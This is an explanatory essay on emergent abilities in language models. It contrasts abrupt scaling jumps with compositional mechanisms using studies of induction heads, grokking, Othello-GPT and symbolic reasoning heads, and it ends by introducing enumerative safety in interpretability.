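Measuring the loss instead of exact match does not show whether a jump came from multiplying probabilities across the answer's tokens or across parts inside the model. If a model gives the right month a probability of q³, its loss is −3 ln q, which falls smoothly from 2.08 to 0.32 as q rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A three-token answer in which each token has probability q has the same total loss. A jump that disappears when researchers measure the loss may therefore still come from parts inside the model.

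Researchers can change how much of the answer a model must produce without changing the problem, for instance by supplying the correct earlier tokens and scoring only the next one. The score then no longer multiplies probabilities across tokens. But if that one token requires three capacities that each work independently with probability q, the probability of getting it right is still q³.

Researchers can also supply one of the capacities. Feucht and colleagues did something close to this when they inserted an internal sum from one question into another. With the sum supplied, the model only has to convert it to a month, so its accuracy should rise from q³ to q, or from 0.13 to 0.5 when q = 0.5. Blocking a capacity should ruin even one-token answers that depend on it.

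### Small blue triangles

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied the multiplicative account in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. Each image showed one shape, a circle or a triangle, that was red or blue and large or small. They trained a model on large red circles and on objects that differed from them in only one property, then had it generate new combinations. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differs from everything in the training data in at least two properties.

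The model produced roughly the right shapes and sizes by the 4th epoch (one pass through the training data), but its objects were mostly red until about the 10th. Around the 20th epoch it could make blue objects in the easier new combinations. Around the 40th it suddenly began to make small blue triangles.

Okawa and colleagues used three classifiers to estimate the probability that each image had the right shape, color and size, then multiplied the three probabilities to score the image. This product rose suddenly, while an additive score rose smoothly. The researchers call the smooth curve deceptive because the task requires all three properties at once.

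The multiplication in this experiment therefore also comes from the scoring. Scoring this way is reasonable, since a small red triangle is not what the user asked for, but Wei gave the same reason for scoring sums by exact match. The classifiers judged only the finished images, so the experiment can't show that three capacities multiply inside the network.

Multiplication may also explain less of the jump than it seems to. The model did not handle color well until late in training, and this limited the joint score. If the shape and size scores are already 1 and the color score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, their product also rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so multiplying them does not make the jump any steeper.

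Okawa and colleagues also give a general model of how abilities combine. A task requires n basic abilities, and at each training step the network acquires each missing one with probability p and never loses it. The chance of having all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If p is 0.05, the chance reaches one half after 14 steps for one ability, 53 for ten and 97 for a hundred. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of n, so even combinations of many abilities don't take much longer.

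Whether the rise is sharper for a combination of abilities depends on the horizontal axis. A single ability goes from a 10% chance to a 90% chance between about steps 2 and 45, while a combination of 100 does so between steps 74 and 134. The combination's rise takes more steps, but it follows a long flat stretch. On a logarithmic axis, which scaling curves usually have, it looks far more abrupt because the number of steps increases by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 22 for the single ability.

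A test on photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair color as the three properties, partly reproduced the order of learning. Okawa and colleagues suggest that composition also explains some of the jumps in larger models, but they varied the amount of training and the data, so this remains a hypothesis. They compare their small models to laboratory mice, and results from mice do not transfer directly to human medicine.

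### Combinations of language skills

Abilities appear much more gradually in the theory of language skills that Arora and Goyal (2023) present in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. The theory assumes that each piece of text requires a random set of skills. For example, to understand "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to work out who "they" are, which requires knowledge of causes, permits and demonstrations. Competence at a skill is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly on texts that require that skill, and competence at a combination of skills is the same share on texts that require all of them.

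Arora and Goyal assume a scaling law instead of modeling training, and ask how a drop in loss is distributed across skills. Much of the loss is unavoidable because human writers could continue most sentences in several ways. Only the loss above this minimum reflects misunderstanding. Under the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, this excess roughly halves when parameters and data both increase tenfold.

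The main result follows from joining texts together. Joining two texts doubles the number of skills required and, on average, doubles the number of errors. If the excess loss then halves, the joined texts have the error rate that single texts had before. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, should therefore be at least as competent at pairs of skills as the original was at single skills. After another tenfold increase in both, the model should be at least that competent at combinations of four.

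Multiplying the skills' success rates gives nearly the same pace. If every skill works 90% of the time, a combination of four works 66% of the time. For the combination to reach 90%, each skill must reach 97.4%. That means cutting each skill's error rate from 10% to 2.6%, about two halvings, which takes two tenfold increases in scale. Composition delays the more complex abilities here but doesn't make them appear suddenly, and Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" the more correct term.

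The theory is instead useful for showing that a model can combine skills in ways it never encountered in training. With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10^14 possible combinations of four, too many for any training text to contain, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them must be able to handle new combinations. The theory doesn't explain how. When a model misunderstands a text, Arora and Goyal count the error against every skill the text requires, even if the model failed at only one. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it can't be used to tell whether one part of a network failed because another did.

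### When no part is useful alone

Composition can also make learning itself uneven. Training strengthens a part to the extent that this lowers the loss, and a part that needs a partner lowers it very little while the partner is weak. As an illustration, let two parts have strengths a and b, and let the output be their product, which should equal 1. With a squared-error loss of ½(1 − ab)², training changes the strengths at the rates

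da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab).

When a and b both start at 0.001, the output takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1 and only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. The loss has no threshold and gives partial credit, yet it stays almost flat and then falls quickly, so changing the metric would not remove this jump.

The induction circuit is the best-studied candidate for this kind of learning. It is a candidate because its induction head needs the marks that the previous-token head supplies. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which is larger when the model makes better use of the earlier text. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and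 induction heads formed in the same window. For the large models, this was 1 to 2% of the way through training. Neither change happened in the one-layer model, which can't form the circuit.

The new ability also made some predictions worse. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

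Two changes that coincide may still have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They changed the architecture so that each position's key could mix in the key of the position before it:

k_j → σk_j + (1 − σ)k_{j−1},

where each head learns its own σ between 0 and 1. This supplies the contribution of the previous-token head for free. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the finished induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

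The case is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of these models' training and did no ablations at full scale. They mention that the models may instead be learning at this point how to pass information between layers in general, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to form together.

The architectural change showed that the previous-token step affects the timing, but it did not show which parts have to develop in an ordinary model. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) examined this in small two-layer transformers. Each network received two labeled handwritten characters, then had to label a third from the same class as one of them. The labels were random in every example, so the network could not memorize them.

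For a while, the networks only guessed between the two labels they were given, with 50% accuracy. Then accuracy suddenly rose to 99.99%. The answer was always a single label, so errors accumulating over several tokens cannot explain the jump.

Singh and colleagues then fixed chosen activations throughout training, a method called "clamping", to study how the rest of the circuit develops. They identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly and propose that the interaction between them may cause the sudden change. One of the three copies the label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had often assumed to be easy. These results are the most direct evidence for factors inside the model, though the networks were tiny.

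The same networks show that a circuit can depend on a kind of part without depending on any particular copy of it. Each network had eight heads in its second layer, and many became induction heads. With only the strongest one, the network got 98% of the answers right, and it did about as well with only the others. Networks limited to one second-layer head from the start also learned the task, but more slowly.

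The timing of such a change can follow a formula. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer and found that only three directions in its parameters account for how an induction head forms. For very long inputs, the time this takes grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

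### Grokking and hidden progress

In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early on but starts doing well on new ones much later, and suddenly. For *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 60 + 60 is 7 because the count returns to 0 at 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to almost 100%.

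Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as positions on five circles, then combines the positions of a and b with the trigonometric identities for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b). For every possible answer c, it adds up terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)),

one for each circle, where w sets how fast that circle turns. All five terms are at their maximum when c is the correct answer, and for other values of c they largely cancel out. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. So in this network, unlike in GPT-J, researchers have identified the step where the two numbers combine.

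This knowledge gave them two progress measures, continuous quantities that change before the visible ability does:

- Restricted loss is the loss on the full set of pairs when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It shows how well the new circuit works without help from memorized answers.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are missing. If it rises, the network has come to rely on the circuit for answers it had previously memorized.

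During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit was forming. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and test pairs. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameter values, removed what was left of the memorized solution.

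The parts of the network that do the addition were mostly working before the jump in score. The main change during the jump was that the network stopped relying on memorized answers, which had interfered with the circuit on new pairs. So grokking does not fit the simplest version of the multiplicative account, in which the score jumps because the last missing part forms.

These measures are hard to use for forecasting. Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies to calculate them, and they found those frequencies by analyzing the finished network. They also point out that the measures can't be used to predict when the jump will come.

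In their appendix, they treat grokking as a combination of limited data, a penalty that favors simpler solutions, and a phase transition, meaning a short period in which the model acquires an ability. They also found phase transitions when the network received fresh examples at every step and so had nothing to gain from memorizing them. They suggest that the solution is hard to reach at first, and that progress speeds up after some threshold.

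One of these additional tests is directly relevant to p^L. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and plotted the loss for each of the six answer tokens separately. Each token's loss had its own sudden drop. The average loss showed several small bumps but completely hid one of the drops, which overlapped with the end of another. Exact match can make smooth learning look abrupt, and this result shows that averaging over tokens can have the opposite effect.

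### Grammar in BERT

A larger model also acquired an internal structure just before a visible ability. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, 2023) trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer transformer that fills in missing words, on books and Wikipedia. They tracked how well the model's attention heads link each word to the words it depends on grammatically, which they call syntactic attention structure. For example, to predict "nests" in a sentence about birds that build ugly nests, a head might attend to "ugly" or "build".

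The ability they tested was telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To date each change, they looked for the sharpest bend in a curve f(t), meaning the training step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

If a score goes from 50 to 51 to 60 at equal intervals, the gain grows from 1 to 9, so the bend at 51 is 9 − 1 = 8. In all three runs, the attention structure appeared first and quickly leveled off. The bend in grammatical ability came next, while the loss was still falling steeply. Both changes remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous metrics and when they replaced training steps with a continuous measure of training progress.

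They then added a penalty for attending to a word's grammatical neighbors. Models trained with this penalty throughout never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities, which is evidence that the structure is necessary for learning grammar and not just a by-product of it. But the penalty may also have kept useful information about neighboring words from reaching the heads, so the missing structure may not explain all of the damage.

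Rewarding the structure throughout training helped early on but led to a worse model later. Suppressing it with a penalty for only the first 3,000 steps led to a better model than normal training did, at least for a while. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns earlier when the penalty is in place. A product of independent skills cannot represent this competition, because improving one skill would never make the others worse.

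### Percolation

Composition can also produce a threshold through the training data, if scattered examples have to connect before a model can generalize from them. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simple invented language. Its grammar determines how parts of speech fit together, and its type constraints determine which properties an entity can have. A man can walk, for instance, but a telephone can't. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes.

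Researchers trained a small GPT-style transformer to write valid sentences, put scrambled sentences in order, and build sentences from given words. Every training step used newly generated sentences, so more steps also meant more data. The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, and shortly afterwards its scores on unscrambling sentences and building them from given words rose on every metric.

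The model took longer to learn which descriptions fit which entities. Its accuracy stayed slightly above 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes, then climbed to 30 to 35%. The model had seen too few pairs of entities and descriptions for memory alone to explain more than 15 to 20%, so it must have inferred the rest.

Lubana and colleagues represent such inferences with a graph that connects each entity to the properties the model has seen it with. Suppose the training data contains sentences in which a man walks, a man is stoic, a lawyer walks and a telephone rings. There is no sentence about a stoic lawyer, but the graph contains a path from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic". In matrix form, the data is

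| | Walk | Stoic | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If D is this matrix, one step of inference gives DDᵀD, where the entry for "lawyer" and "stoic" is no longer zero. The entry for "lawyer" and "ring" stays zero after any number of steps because no path connects them.

Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics and physics, describes how such a graph becomes connected as someone adds links at random. With few links, it consists of many small clusters. Once the share of possible links exceeds

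p_c ≈ 1/√(|E||K|),

where |E| is the number of entities and |K| the number of properties, one large cluster begins to form. For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 0.25%, or 402 of the 162,000 possible pairs. With four times as many properties, it takes twice as many pairs. The large cluster grows continuously from zero, so the theory predicts a bend in the curve and not a vertical jump.

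When Lubana and colleagues increased the number of descriptive properties, the network began to generalize later but learned the grammar and the other constraints as before. They report that the percolation model predicts how the transition shifts. If so, researchers can use it to calculate the effect of a change in advance, which they cannot do with Nanda and colleagues' progress measures.

The experiment is also the basis for a new definition. Lubana and colleagues call a capability emergent, as data, compute or parameters increase, if three conditions hold:

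- Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the capability.
- Several tasks show such an improvement at the same time.
- The model acquires a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the capability, and progress on the capability correlates with learning that structure.

By this definition, in-context learning is emergent because it improves many tasks at once. GPT-3's sudden improvement at addition would not qualify on its own. Someone would have to find other tasks that improved at the same model size and identify the structure the largest model had learned.

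In the third condition, "structure" means a regularity in the data, such as a grammar, so the condition does not bring the two senses of emergence together, though it may seem to. The links in the percolation graph connect words, not attention heads or neurons. A model could meet all three conditions without anyone having measured an interaction effect between its parts.

### From training steps to model size

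Almost all of these jumps happened while a single model trained, and most of the models were very small. A jump during training need not produce a jump on a scaling curve, where each point is a finished model. For example, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning at about 0.4 in models of many sizes after the window in which it formed. Tests of only the finished models would have shown a difference between one layer and two, but no jump at larger sizes.

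A jump during training can turn into a jump with scale if some models stop training before they reach it. If every model in a family trains on 300 billion tokens, and the transition comes at 1,000 billion tokens for the smallest model, 400 billion for the next and 100 billion for the largest, only the largest will have the ability when training ends. Another possible explanation is that a smaller model lacks the capacity for one of the parts, however long it trains. Both explanations require evidence from models of different sizes, preferably with several seeds at each size, since one run may fail by chance.

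Some theories address size directly. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) proposes that models build advanced skills out of basic ones, and can combine a set of skills when a path in a graph connects every pair of them. This produces a phase transition, whereas Arora and Goyal derived gradual improvement. Both theories start from combinations of skills, but only one predicts a jump, so composition alone does not settle whether one should occur.

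Chess provides some evidence from real models of different sizes. According to Chen and colleagues, BIG-Bench's developers found that only large models could find a checkmating move, while the ability to suggest legal moves had been improving steadily at smaller sizes. The developers proposed that finding checkmate depends on making legal moves, since a checkmating move has to be legal. That fits the multiplicative account, but making legal moves is only one of the factors. The ability to recognize checkmate may itself have appeared abruptly, and we can't tell from the models' moves alone whether it did.

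## Criteria and experiments for telling the two apart

Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergent" for systems that reorganize so that a much shorter description can predict their behavior. In their view, neither a steep scaling curve nor interacting parts are enough to make an ability emergent.

Their standard comes from physics. To simulate a liquid molecule by molecule, a physicist has to follow the position and momentum of each one, while fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure. Replacing many variables with a few in this way is coarse-graining. It succeeds if the few variables "screen off" the rest, meaning that anyone who knows them gains nothing by also knowing the details. For an output y, a coarse-grained variable m and the full microscopic state x, this means

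P(y | m, x) = P(y | m).

In a model that adds, m could be the sum. Once the model's internal state represents 95, its answer should not depend on whether the question was 36 + 59 or 41 + 54.

### Five conditions and a missing piece

Krakauer and colleagues apply the term "emergence" when at least some of these conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more components of a generic kind leads to a new internal organization with a simple description.
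- Criticality: a rapid change, such as a phase transition, leads to an organization that calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to represent many cases.
- Generalization: abilities from one task help with different tasks.

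An odd or abrupt curve is not enough for any of them. In "double descent", for example, a network's test error falls as the network gets larger, then rises, then falls again. Krakauer and colleagues don't count this as emergence, partly because ordinary linear regression can do the same. They find unpublished work by Guth and Ménard more persuasive because the peak in error coincided with a qualitative change in the statistics of the network's weights.

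They ask for evidence from inside the network because they distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, without anyone having designed it to. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in structure from a complex environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, so it may have built in an ability piece by piece. Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties, as when birds that follow local rules form a flock that avoids obstacles together. But anyone claiming emergence in such a system has to describe both the local mechanism and the global property.

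This is also why they deny that a jump caused by adding a program's last missing piece is emergence. Suppose a program needs five routines, and the last one written is the loop that runs the other four. Adding the loop raises the program's score from 0 to 100%, but the program has no shorter description than before. In the extreme case, a knowledge-in system could copy every regularity in its environment separately and never form a coarse-grained model. By this standard, the steep rise that occurs when ten gradually improving skills all become reliable is not emergence either, unless the model also reorganizes internally.

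### A third standard

Their position makes abruptness irrelevant, since the length of a description doesn't depend on how quickly a network came to fit it. It also requires more than interacting parts. For example, a network could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with one unit for each sum that is active only if both numbers match. Its answers depend on an interaction between the two inputs, but the shortest description of how it works is the table of 10,000 answers.

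Coarse-graining can also succeed where parts don't interact. Physicists can calculate the pressure of an ideal gas by adding up the impacts of molecules that don't affect one another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the outputs of a cluster of neurons add up to a position on a circle, and that position is a useful summary even if each neuron contributes independently. Coarse-graining is therefore a third standard, and a system can meet it without showing compositional emergence, or the reverse.

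The standard has its own weaknesses. It sets no minimum amount of compression, so a description with a million variables might count for a model with 8 billion parameters. It also fails to distinguish a short description for scientists from a compressed representation that the network itself uses. Temperature is only the first kind, because it describes a gas concisely but no mechanism in the gas uses it. Krakauer and colleagues also say that emergence requires the "identification" of the coarse-grained variables. Taken literally, this would mean that an ability becomes emergent only when researchers identify its circuit.

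Researchers arguably need to identify the variables before they can claim emergence. Berti and colleagues apply this standard by asking whether a low-dimensional circuit tracks an ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the ability, and whether the weights give no further help in predicting the ability once the circuit is known. According to them, most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested this way.

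### The case for a looser usage

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, would apply the word "emergent" much more widely. A network that recognizes cats has an ability that no neuron or layer has by itself. Each neuron performs a simple operation, and the ability is spread across the weights. The operations must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. For Havlík, such an ability is emergent whether its scaling curve is steep or shallow.

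He also rejects the argument by Lu and colleagues that abilities are not truly emergent if they depend on examples in the prompt. He argues that examples and questions are both patterns of input to the neurons, so what the network does with them is its own behavior.

This usage is close to how Anderson and Hopfield thought about wholes and parts, and whether an ability counts as emergent doesn't change when someone picks a new metric or publishes a circuit. But any ability of a nonlinear network would qualify, including that of the network with 10,000 stored sums, so no experiment could separate emergent abilities from others.

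Havlík also claims that nobody can deduce a network's abilities from the behavior of its neurons. The network that adds modulo 113 is a counterexample, since Nanda and colleagues worked out from its parts how it adds. Havlík argues more convincingly that it is hard to predict which abilities training will produce, citing Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one starting weight by about 10^−10 can affect a network as much as giving all its weights new random values. But that finding is about the outcome of training, and it may still be possible to analyze a network once it is trained.

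### What each experiment can show

The practical questions are the same whichever usage one prefers. The table lists the main experiments and the conclusions they do not support.

| Experiment | What it can show | Sense it bears on | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same outputs | Whether a jump depends on the metric | Scale | That large and small models work the same way inside |
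| Enlarge the test set | Whether small models succeed rarely or never | Scale | That anyone could have forecast the large model's score |
| Train many seeds at each size | Whether a jump comes from size or from chance | Scale | That all successful runs use the same mechanism |
| Track checkpoints during training | When a score or an internal structure changes | Scale, but only if researchers compare several sizes | That finished models of different sizes will show a jump, or that the structure caused the ability |
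| Ablate parts singly | Which parts the behavior needs | Composition | That the parts interact, unless each removal alone brings the score to zero |
| Ablate parts singly and jointly | The interaction effect, on a chosen scale | Composition | That smaller models lack the ability |
| Swap internal states between inputs | Whether a coarse-grained variable controls the output | Coarse-graining | That the variable's parts interact, or that it appeared suddenly |

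The exception for single ablations follows from the interaction formula. If the score is zero when either A or B is missing, then

I = f(A,B) − 0 − 0 + f(neither) = f(A,B) + f(neither).

A probability can't be negative, so the interaction effect is at least as large as the intact model's score. No order-preserving rescaling of the score can remove the interaction, because adding A helps only when B is present.

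### Both senses: learning a rule from examples

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied a task that fits this exception. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. For instance, after "lamp river lamp" and "stone cloud stone", "fish table" should continue with "fish". This is an ABA rule, while an ABB rule repeats the second word. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on which ones usually occur together. It got 95% right.

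Three kinds of attention head seem to do the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark each example's last word with its role, A or B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word with that role in the unfinished example.

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word was A in one and B in the other, then moved activations between them. The answer shifted toward the other rule when they moved activations at the layers and positions their account predicts. They also removed heads of each kind, starting with the most influential, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead started with the least influential heads in the same layers, it reached zero only after almost all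 the heads were gone.

The formula above gives a large interaction effect among the kinds of head. The control shows that the number of missing heads was not the problem, but it doesn't rule out general damage, since the influential heads may also be important for other tasks. Yang and colleagues add that the heads keep some information about the particular words, so the roles are only approximately abstract.

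The evidence for scale emergence is weaker. Berti and colleagues report that researchers found the same three stages in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, had no robust symbol abstraction heads and did poorly on the task. Berti and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only beyond a certain scale or amount of training data.

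In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) give a reason to favor data. They trained transformers with the smallest GPT-2's architecture from scratch on a similar task, and these networks did develop symbol abstraction heads. To measure how much a network relied on roles, they replaced the average activation for one role with that for the other and counted how often the answer changed to the one the opposite rule would give. This "flip rate" was 0% with a training vocabulary of 50 words, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate at 100 words from 5% to 95%. A network with no attention heads reached 100% with a large vocabulary.

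GPT-2's small size therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Li and Webb's networks did not form the other two kinds of head and used another method to apply the rule, so nobody has shown that the full circuit fits in a network of that size. The induction circuit is a clearer, though tiny, example of both senses of emergence, because transformers can form it with two layers but not one, and its two parts depend on each other.

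Li and Webb's experiment also shows why checkpoints are easy to misread. With vocabularies of 50 or 100 words, the networks reached 95% accuracy while the flip rate was still at or near zero. The flip rate rose sharply only after much longer training. The networks changed how they solved the task at a point when their accuracy had little room left to improve.

### Scale only: a threshold for memorized facts

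The best candidate for scale emergence without composition is the learning of biographies that Gu and colleagues mixed into web text. Models learned the biographies only above a critical size, and the threshold also appeared in the loss. The proposed explanation is competition for limited capacity, which does not require any part to depend on another.

However, this evidence all comes from outputs and losses, so it can't show that the parts don't interact. To show that, researchers would have to remove the parts that store each of two biographies, first separately and then together, and find that the combined damage equals the sum of the separate damages. Even then, the parts behind a single biography might interact, for instance if one recognizes the name and another supplies the birthplace. Berti and colleagues also report that Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when models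 learned to calculate slopes. Those models generalized from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so memorized facts can't fully explain their ability.

### Composition only: Othello-GPT

Researchers can find much of a model's structure without comparing it with smaller models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line between two of their own. The network's only input was the sequence of squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

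Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data. They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, but two-layer probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. On an untrained network, two-layer probes had an error rate of about 26%.

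To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe reads from its activations, researchers changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left unchanged. The method worked at least as well for boards that no legal game could reach.

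*Emergent World Representations* concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially nonlinear. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler code with the categories "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" and "empty". Adding a single direction to the residual stream at each layer flips a disc in this code. The code had looked complicated only because the earlier probes classified discs as black or white, and a disc's color depends on both whose turn it is and whose disc it is.

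Krakauer and colleagues consider Othello-GPT a possible case of emergence through compression, and they point out that it involved no scaling. They say there is only weak evidence that the board representation causes the predictions, which seems too harsh given how well the interventions worked. They also worry that the internal model may be a large "bag of heuristics" and so less compressed than it seems.

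That phrase comes from *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report that found many narrow rules in the network. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. In a discussion of the report, one reader pointed out that a transformer can't start from the finished board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in later layers. Such a collection of rules may therefore be close to the best this kind of network can do.

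The objection weakens the claim that the network calculates the board in a compact way. The board can still be a good coarse-grained variable, since changing it changes the predicted moves as expected. The narrow rules also support compositional emergence. In the example, when B4 is empty, an earlier neuron blocks the neuron that makes the update, so the later neuron's effect depends on the earlier one. None of this shows whether a smaller network would also play legal moves.

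### Neither sense

High accuracy without an abstract mechanism can still depend on interacting steps, so it is not necessarily an example of the remaining combination. In another of Li and Webb's experiments, every word in the training data appeared only as A or only as B. The networks had near-perfect accuracy on new puzzles of this kind, but the flip rate was near zero. With a vocabulary of 100 words, they failed when the test reversed the words' roles. They had probably learned to recognize the rule from the example's last word. They still had to use that information to decide which word of the unfinished pattern to copy, so one step depended on another.

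A fixed word association is a better case. Even a one-layer transformer without neurons can learn one, and because its heads' contributions to the logits are summed, the interaction effect should be close to zero when measured in log-odds. Havlík would presumably still call the association emergent if it were spread over several heads.

### Three-digit addition from start to finish

GPT-3 scored 1%, 8% and 80% on addition at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored other arithmetic tasks but not this one, so its per-digit accuracy has to be calculated. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, that accuracy would be the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. On a logarithmic size axis, a line through the first two values reaches 100% at about 100 billion parameters. The largest model did slightly worse than this line predicts, so per-digit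 accuracy shows no sudden jump.

The power law that Schaeffer and his co-authors assumed makes a forecast possible without knowing the number of digits. It implies that

−ln(accuracy) = L(N/c)^α,

which is itself a power law in N, whatever the value of L. At 6 and 13 billion parameters, the left side is 4.61 and 2.53. Continuing the curve to 175 billion gives 0.34, or an accuracy of 72%. Because the two small scores are rounded, the forecast could be anywhere from 60% to 83%, a range that includes the measured 80%. A straight line through the raw scores gave 32%. This doesn't prove that the jump was predictable, because the choice of curve benefits from hindsight and two points will fit any curve of this kind. But it does show that the three scores are compatible with smooth improvement.

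The size of the test set matters less here. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 1% on 2,000 questions, which is about 20 right answers. Always guessing 999, the most common sum, would get two right on average. The model could therefore already add a little, so the ability was not strictly "absent in smaller models."

Other steps in the procedure are missing. The scores come from one training run per size. Checkpoints would show whether the 13-billion-parameter model was still improving when training ended. They might also reveal sudden changes in performance on individual digits, like those Nanda and colleagues found in a small network that added five-digit numbers.

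The evidence about the internal mechanism comes from other models. According to Berti and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2024, not the group that studied BERT) found that language models form internal states for partial results, digit by digit, with an important transition around layer 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for particular pairs of last digits, and Llama 3 8B has separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. Researchers could test whether those groups interact by ablating the units and tens groups separately and together, and scoring only the tens digit. The interaction effect should be about zero for 347 + 231, which has no carry, but not for 347 + 238, where the tens digit depends on a carried 1.

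Accuracy per digit could rise smoothly with scale even if the model relied on such interactions. Suppose GPT-3 combined two digits in a step that needs both, and guessed correctly 10% of the time if either was missing. Using the estimated accuracies per digit, the interaction effect of the two inputs would be 0.12, 0.33 and 0.83 at the three sizes. The mechanism would be interactive in every model and become more reliable with scale. But the scores could be the same if only the largest model combined the digits this way and the smaller ones relied on remembered sums. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure the probability of each digit and perform the joint ablations in open models of several sizes from one family.

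## How the two senses are confused in arguments about interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained network's behavior in terms of its internal parts. Its most ambitious goal is enumerative safety, which means using a complete list of a model's features to certify that the model is safe. Both senses of emergence complicate this goal, but in different ways, and critics and defenders of interpretability sometimes confuse the two senses.

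### What a complete list would guarantee

Developers want to know that a model will never deceive or manipulate anyone. Testing can't establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, suggests going through the model's features instead, since a model has a limited number of them. Someone with a full list of them could make claims that begin "for every feature in this model". The paper calls this "a significant step towards" showing that certain types of circuits don't exist, and a possible way to catch problems that nobody had thought to look for.

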